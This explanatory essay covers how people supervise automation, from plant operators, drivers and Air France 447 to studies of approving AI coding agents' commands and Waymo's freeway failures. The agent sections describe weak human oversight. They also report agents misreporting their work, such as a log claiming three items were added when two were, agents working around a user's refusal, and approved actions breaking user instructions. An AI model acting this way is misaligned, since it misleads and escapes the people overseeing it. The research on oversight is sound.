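The running picture that Bainbridge described is now called situation awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of one's surroundings. Mica Endsley, the American engineer who developed the concept, also included a third part, projecting what will happen next.

The night operator perceives the state of the plant if she sees that the cooling valve is at 90 per cent. She comprehends it if she realises that the computer is making up for a weak flow of water. If she remembers that the valve was half open an hour ago, she can project that it will be fully open in about 15 minutes. A glance at the screen is enough only for perception, because comprehension and projection depend on what she already knows and what she has been following.

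Situation awareness is knowing what the plant is doing now, while a mental model is an understanding of how the plant works. An operator who has lost track of the plant can catch up in a few minutes if her mental model is good, but with a poor one she can look at accurate readings for an hour without understanding them.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of automation on awareness in 1995. People made navigation decisions with the help of a computer adviser, which then failed. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide without it. Their awareness had also been poorer, and they seem to have understood the situation less well even though they had seen the same information. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

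This may be why ordinary methods of keeping operators involved can fail. Plant managers often require operators to write down readings every hour, but Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The log may also leave out the reading that matters. For example, the night operator may record a steady 80 degrees while the pump fails.

### Taking over a car

Drivers have much less time to catch up. A driver whose car has been steering itself may be reading when the car sounds an alert. To take over, she has to look up, put her hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, work out what the traffic is doing, and choose a response. Researchers usually measure the time from the alert until she first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. This takeover time is easy to measure, but it mostly shows how fast she can reach the controls.

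In a 2017 review, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found an average reaction time of about three seconds. In their own simulator experiment, which had no emergency and no time limit, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, and longer on average if they had been reading. An average of three seconds would therefore be a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give, because designers also have to allow for the slowest drivers.

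Takeover time alone can be a misleading measure of how well drivers take over. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster, but their responses were generally worse. They had less time to check their mirrors and tended to brake harder.

Drivers take much longer to steer well again than to retake the controls. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking back control to stabilise the car's position in its lane. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than a kilometre in 40 seconds, and the driver can be legally and physically in control for most of that distance while still steering poorly.

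Drivers can sometimes avoid a crash in less than 40 seconds. Merat's drivers could brake well before their steering settled, and braking alone is often enough. The time a person needs to take over therefore depends on the task.

Simulator results may also be too optimistic. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. In a reliable car, a driver might go years between takeovers. People were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, as many drivers probably will be once they no longer have to watch the road.

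### The Human Cognitive Reliability model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants need to estimate the chance that operators will respond too late. In 1984, Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic produced the Human Cognitive Reliability model for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. The model calculates this chance separately for each of Rasmussen's levels.

The model starts from the median response time, T<sub>½</sub>, by which half of all crews have responded. The chance that a crew has still not responded after time t is:

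P(t) = exp{−[((t / T<sub>½</sub>) − γ) / η]<sup>β</sup>}

Here γ is the fraction of the median time that passes before anyone responds, η sets how spread out the responses are, and β sets the shape of the curve. The last column of the table gives the result when a crew has twice the median time.

| Performance | β | γ | η | No response at twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.8% |
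| Rule-based | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.601 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.791 | 18.9% |

For knowledge-based performance, for example, (2 − 0.5) / 0.791 is 1.90. Raised to the power 0.8, this is 1.67, and exp(−1.67) is 0.189.

At the median time, all three curves give a 50 per cent chance of no response. They separate afterwards because some crews take very long to reason their way to an answer. The chance of no response falls to 1.8 per cent at twice the median time for a crew using a skill, about 3.4 times for one following a rule, and about five times for one reasoning. Reasoning also has a longer median. If half of all crews can work out an unfamiliar fault within 20 minutes, the model implies that about one in five will still be working on it after 40.

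The engineer can also lengthen the median response time for unfavourable conditions. In the published tables, low vigilance on a quiet watch adds 28 per cent, and a novice takes 44 per cent longer than an average operator. The median for a novice on a quiet watch is therefore 1.28 × 1.44, or 1.84, times the standard one. If the novice has to reason about a fault and has twice the standard median time to respond, the chance of not responding in that time is about 46 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the standard median.

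These numbers are less certain than they look. In the late 1980s, the same institute timed licensed crews in simulated emergencies at several American nuclear plants. The response times did not fall neatly into three curves matching the levels analysts had assigned. The institute's revised method dropped those levels and grouped responses by the kind of cue that prompts them, such as an alarm or a reading that passes a set limit.

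These experiments are stronger evidence against the coefficients than against Rasmussen's distinction. Analysts had to guess which level a crew would use, and crews can change level partway through a task. The crews also had procedures for most of the emergencies, so the experiments probably included very little pure reasoning. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen’s SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) examines how time pressure and training move people between levels.

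The model also treats any response as a success, so an engineer has to estimate the chance of a wrong response separately. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators responded promptly but made the accident worse.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

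The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storms. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier for a scheduled rest, and two co-pilots were in the seats. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, so the aircraft would no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose too far.

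Nothing was wrong with the engines or the wings, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the crew had kept it level and left the thrust alone. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which is only slightly longer than Merat's drivers needed to steady a car.

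He kept pulling back for most of the remaining time. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling steeply with its nose still up. None of the three said that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

All three kinds of performance failed. The co-pilot's control movements were abrupt and too large, and for the first half-minute the aircraft rocked from side to side while he tried to level the wings, much as the temperature swings under Bainbridge's inexperienced operator. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed gave a nose angle and thrust setting to use, but neither co-pilot called for it. When the situation no longer matched anything they recognised, they couldn't work out what the aircraft was doing.

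The instruments made that reasoning harder. When the measured speed was extremely low, the computers rejected the readings needed for the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The captain had the most difficulty understanding the situation because he arrived during the emergency and had not seen the climb that caused it.

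The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally does the flying, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may never have had the skill they needed, which is the problem Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of operators. People often cite this crash as proof that automation erodes flying skill, but the BEA's findings support this slightly different account.

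The BEA studied 13 other flights on which similar aircraft had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Some of those crews didn't recognise the problem either, but all kept control of the aircraft.

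## Approving the actions of AI agents

The Air France crew had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was falling. A programmer who supervises an AI agent usually has more time, because the agent can stop before an action and wait for her answer. She doesn't have to spot the right moment to intervene or take over a machine in motion. Studies published in 2026 suggest that people are still not good at approving an agent's actions, which would mean that these demands are not the only reason people monitor automation badly.

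### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt is an AI agent's request for permission to take its next action. In a programming agent, the prompt usually shows a command, a line of text that tells the computer to do something, such as list or delete files. The user can refuse the command, allow it once, or give longer-lasting permission. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, the agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from permission for a whole session or longer.

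Many prompts are easy to judge. A programmer recognises a command that lists files, knows it is harmless and allows it, which is rule-based performance. But the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. To judge the request properly, she has to know what the file contains, whether the agent has changed it, and what else on her computer it could affect. This is knowledge-based performance, and the prompt gives her very little of the information she needs.

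The person approving an action may also need to remember what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The approval prompt alone doesn't show that sending the report would break the user's instruction.

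Most requests are harmless, so the programmer nearly always approves them. Reading each one carefully delays the work and usually turns up nothing. After a few hundred prompts, pressing "allow" can become a skill that she performs without reading the command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for approval every three minutes, a user would see 400 prompts a week, and giving each one a minute's thought would take nearly seven hours.

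People call this approval fatigue, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, and need not mean that the user trusts the agent more. A break might help a tired user but would do little for one with a deadline. Refusing can also be unrewarding. One person interviewed for the study refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

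*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that inadequate user review contributed to the problems in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had told them too little. Some reports involved both. Users may have turned off the prompts partly because they learned little from them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the largest experiment on approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving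 it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of those that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through.

With this many testers, chance alone could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. We can be less sure how well the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command destroyed something. In the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, L was close to zero, so approving without reading may have been a sensible way to finish the job. A programmer with years of work on her computer has a better reason to read each command before approving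 it. But she probably sees a dangerous command much less often than once a session, and people tend to miss rare targets.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those where the automated checker was in use. People evidently do let serious harm through in their own projects. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who approve actions by hand may do different work from other users, so the gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be.

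Either a vigilance decrement or differences between testers could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's figures. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could see a late command, and people who click quickly probably get through more prompts. Suppose three-quarters of the testers are careful, catch 21 per cent of dangerous commands and never reach 50 prompts. The rest are quick, catch 5 per cent and go well past 50. Together, the two groups catch 17 per cent of early commands. Only the quick testers see late commands, so the catch rate falls to 5 per cent without anyone becoming less attentive.

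Anthropic could check this by taking only the testers who passed 50 prompts and comparing those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would also help, but anyone who caught the first would be on guard for the next. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a much smaller study that gives some evidence of a decline within the same people. Researchers watched four software engineers work with an AI assistant and saw their engagement decline as a task went on.

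The vendor recorded only decisions, which don't show whether testers failed to read the command or read it and didn't see the danger. A simpler display might help testers who read the command, but not those who didn't.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with its automated checker. Using an outside vendor reduces the risk of bias in recording the answers, but Anthropic still designed the test and decided what to publish. The developer Simon Willison (2026) responded in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He readily accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the checker's resistance to attack.

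Even allowing for these problems, the testers performed poorly. If people with something to lose caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it. If ten in every 1,000 prompts asked for something the user didn't want, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, which is more than real users do. Researchers need to know which requests users refuse to tell whether they are paying attention.

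If a refusal counts as reporting a signal, the testers in the experiment had a hit rate of 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands they refused. If they also refused 3 per cent of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. They would be poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to refuse either. With the same sensitivity and a criterion at the midpoint, they would catch about 65 per cent of dangerous commands but refuse about 35 per cent of harmless ones, which would make the agent nearly useless. This calculation combines two different groups of people, and lapses of attention could produce the same numbers.

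Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. This shows that they are willing to say no, but the two rates measure different things. With a prompt, users decide only whether a command may run, while with a plan they consider how to do a whole task. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design or has thought of something to add, so rejection is often part of working out the plan.

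The 39 per cent rate may also partly explain the 97 per cent rate. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrate their supervision on the plan to reduce the supervision needed later. They use the plan to bring out missing details and to state what the agent should leave alone. A programmer who has sent a plan back twice has good reason to expect acceptable commands from the third version.

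The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If users mostly silence prompts they would have approved anyway, the approval rate for the remaining prompts falls. If the least careful users turn prompts off altogether, the remaining users will seem more careful than users in general.

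### Automatic approval and interruptions

People who let an agent run can still watch it and interrupt. As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve everything automatically more often, but they also interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

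Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, though people may watch less than they say.

Automatic approval roughly doubled with experience and interruptions nearly doubled, but these figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely. If people mostly interrupt agents that are running without asking for approval, the extra interruptions could come from having more such sessions. The experienced users are also people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions, and they may have worked differently from the start.

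Most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). A user can be good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task and still miss a command that would leak a password. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting.

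People supervise AI agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also estimates that 0.8 per cent of all actions were irreversible, so people may be able to undo most unsupervised mistakes.

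### Other experiments on approval

Independent researchers have found better performance than Anthropic did, though in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action still approved 40 per cent of those 7.

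These people may have been paying attention when they approved the agent's requests. Nearly all of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. They approved 32 per cent of the other overreaching requests, and approved an unrequested public post about their travels only 21 per cent of the time.

Yan also had 35 people set rules in advance for whether the agent could always take a certain kind of action, could never take it, or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. People in all of Yan's groups felt highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a user is stopping actions she didn't ask for.

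Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed the requests in one of four ways:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
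| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals when they had more information, but they took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference from the log could be due to chance. With or without the statement, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

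scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* has much more data, collected under looser conditions. It analyses about 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game, who had to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats. The game warned players about these, but the average player still missed a third of them. Players missed more towards the end of a game, possibly because they were rushing to finish.

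| Study | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | 34% | 66% |

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the people who saw bad requests often. Research on rare targets would predict this gap, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would have to vary only how often bad requests appear.

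### More output than a person can read

Approval prompts cover only some of what an agent produces. It also writes code, reports and a running commentary, and Mitchell and colleagues note that it produces these faster than users can meaningfully review them. The median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. If an agent writes 1,000 words a minute for 45 minutes, a user who reads 250 words a minute needs three hours to read its output. If she supervises four such agents at once, she can read only a sixteenth of their output as it appears. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the ways such systems can fail.

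Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read, and they use shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and some took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These are reasonable ways to save time, but they fail when the tests miss a fault or the agent departs from its plan.

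*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from another Microsoft team, describes three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 people supervised several tasks at once and could inspect each step. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed it, but the order contained only two.

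The team then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

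### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the user of an agent has to do her own work while supervising the agent's. She can't keep up with following its plan, remembering its earlier actions and foreseeing the consequences of the next one, so she takes shortcuts and stops reading closely. She also gets less practice at the work the agent does for her and at thinking critically about it. As a result, she gets worse at judging the agent's actions while it takes on harder tasks.

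Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could affect the agent. Companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired user may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and if the company counts her approval as success, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, though they present it as a risk and don't measure it.

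One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but using them takes attention and judgement, the abilities they believe users are losing.

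Their paper reviews other people's research, and some of its claims have stronger support than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve dangerous actions, and gives weaker evidence that they do so more often as a session goes on. Neither result shows a lasting loss of ability, because a night's rest might restore a tester's attention. The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is still limited, as the mixed results from colonoscopy show.

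Any decline in programmers' skill may also come from handing over the work rather than from overseeing the agent. A programmer who hands over her work could lose practice even if she never had to approve anything, while one who reads the agent's code carefully might learn from it. To separate these effects, researchers could test programmers' ability to find dangerous commands, then randomly assign them to write code themselves, use an agent without reviewing its work, or use one and review its work closely. They could test everyone again a year later, when the programmers are well rested.

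## Dividing the work between people and machines

A programmer who spends her day approving an agent's commands is doing the job that the agent's designers left for her. They could have divided the work differently, and engineers have argued since 1951 about how to split it between people and machines.

### The Fitts list

In that year, a committee of the US National Research Council was thinking about a future air traffic control system and had to consider which jobs to give to people and which to machines. Its report, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited, compared the two in 11 statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce them. In shortened form, they are:

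| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
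| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer can use this list to assign each task in a job to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. At the chemical plant, holding the tank at 80 degrees is repetitive, so the computer does it. Working out why the valve is drifting takes induction and judgement, so the night operator does that. This is a sensible first step, and de Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list more than any other method.

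The list doesn't show how one task affects another. If the computer takes over temperature control, the operator loses practice that helps her diagnose faults, although the list still includes diagnosis among her strengths. Sidney Dekker and David Woods therefore reject the list, saying it relies on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

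The list also leaves out fatigue, motivation and any task that neither people nor machines do well. Watching a reliable machine may be such a task. The 1951 committee suspected this, and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when one broke down. Readers remembered the list better than this warning. Fitts himself later called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

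Some of the list's entries are also out of date, as the committee expected when it compared people only with "present-day machines". The list rated people above machines at storing large amounts of information, but no designer would now give people that job for that reason.

### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list gives each task to one side or the other, but people and computers often share a decision. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale for how much authority the computer has. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sets out a version with ten levels:

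1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

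The scale helps a designer decide who has the final say and what the person will find out. An AI agent that asks for approval before acting is at level 5. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode, which gave the operator about 15 seconds to veto a launch, is at level 6.

A system's level of automation doesn't help a designer decide whether the operator can use the authority to veto an action. A system is at level 6 whether it allows 15 hours for a veto, which gives the operator time to investigate, or too little time to do so. A single number also hides differences between parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plant's computer might only suggest a diagnosis, at level 4, but move a cooling valve without asking, at level 7.

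Engineers can take numbered levels of automation too literally. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings said that students who hear of a level five will try to design to level five. A single drone mission may need different levels in different phases of flight.

### Adding expertise and uncertainty

Cummings wanted engineers to ask what kind of thinking a task needs, so she took Rasmussen's three levels of performance, added expertise as a fourth, and plotted them against uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when nobody can tell exactly what is happening. The cause may be outside the system, such as birds near an airport, or inside it, such as an iced-up sensor.

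In her scheme, skill-based work is the best candidate for automation, provided the sensors are reliable. Much of this work involves measuring and correcting the difference between the actual state and the intended one, which computers do faster and more consistently than people. Self-driving mining trucks follow their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road.

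Rule-based work may be suitable for automation if the rules are well established and tested. Cummings thinks people and computers often do it better together, because a computer uses only the variables its designers thought of. For example, a route planner can find the fastest road but may lack data about an accident on it.

For knowledge-based work, the computer can organise and filter information while a person does the reasoning. Cummings also leaves expert judgement to people, with the computer as a teammate. She counts people as experts only if they have used their knowledge in very different conditions. By this standard, a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours.

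Here is how the scheme divides the work of flying an airliner:

| Task | Kind of performance | Uncertainty | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding height, heading and speed | Skill-based | Low | The autopilot does it |
| Responding to an engine warning | Rule-based | Moderate, because one alert can indicate several faults | The pilot and computer share it |
| Choosing where to land without engines | Knowledge-based, helped by expertise | High | The pilot decides, with the computer's help |

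The captain of US Airways flight 1549 faced the last of these tasks in January 2009, after birds had disabled both engines. He decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport. According to Cummings, the Airbus's computers meanwhile worked out the best gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft's pitch, which pilots find difficult to do well. This made it easier to reach the river safely.

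Work was divided the same way on Air France 447, but the crew lacked the knowledge to cope when the autopilot handed over control. The scheme identifies when a system needs a person, but it can't ensure that the person is ready. It also relies on people becoming experts through experience of failures, and reliable automation gives them less of that experience.

Driving is harder to divide than flying, although steering a car is just as much a skill as steering an aircraft. A car's computers have to interpret a crowded street, rather than just measure height and speed directly as an aircraft's can. In 2014, Cummings gave a traffic officer's hand signals as an example of something that looks simple but is extremely difficult for a driverless car.

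### How more automation affects recovery from failures

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to find out what people gain and lose as a computer does more of the work. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team counted a system as more automated if it had more authority at some stage of the work, or if it also took over a later stage, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information.

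They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is based on comparing each pair of conditions in an experiment. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition always had the higher score, −1 if it always had the lower score, and 0 if there was no overall tendency. They treated two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
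|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made recovery from automation failures worse. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The result for workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for situation awareness barely passed it.

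These figures measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could result whether operators needed two extra seconds or two extra minutes to recover. The participants in all but four experiments were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose.

The trade-off seemed much steeper when automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. Among the experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern. The −0.90 is weak evidence for this advice, because only two of those experiments measured recovery and members of the same team ran both. The advice is still plausible, since a person who chooses an action has to think about the situation first.

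Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt, more broadly, that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. They would rather draw design principles from observation. Wickens (2017), one of Onnasch's co-authors, defends the trade-off as a guide to design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of the doubts about its usefulness.

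Evidence from other settings is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found a worse level of mental workload than in manual driving, and others found a similar level. At the 2018 workshop, Cummings described a small experiment in which supervising a drone through a computer helped people in normal conditions. It could slow them down in a simulated accident, but they did no worse than people who controlled the drone by hand. A designer can reasonably expect heavy automation to make people somewhat worse at recovering from problems, but she would have to test her own system to find out how much worse.

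### Checkable answers and closed freeways

In 2014, Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now". That has changed, as AI systems now write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians could not.

These problems suit AI partly because someone can check the answer before relying on it. A program can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time, so the AI system can try many times and keep a proof that passes. When a car is travelling at 60 miles an hour, the system driving it has only one attempt at a decision, and nobody can check that decision before the car acts on it.

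Waymo's robotaxis show that a machine can perform well on average and still fail in strange ways. In an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Yet they kept driving into freeway construction zones.

Six Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven more did so in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software, made more remote human assistance available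 and resumed freeway driving in late June.

The problem came back on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* reports that workers were standing on the freeway ahead. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that there were no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced a new recall on November 20.

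A human driver needs very little reasoning to handle a construction closure. She sees cones across a lane and stays out of it, which is rule-based performance. In Rasmussen's terms, the software either missed the sign or applied the wrong rule. An AI system can therefore succeed at difficult reasoning and fail at something a learner driver finds easy. This doesn't fit Cummings's scheme, in which tasks become harder to automate as they require more thought. In the same scheme, uncertainty also makes tasks harder to automate, and that part has held up better. A closure changes the meaning of a familiar road, and no two closures look quite alike.

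Cummings's traffic officer example has also happened in real life. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software had interpreted the gesture correctly, which had seemed the difficult part in 2014, but it did not treat the instruction as still in force once the officer was out of view.

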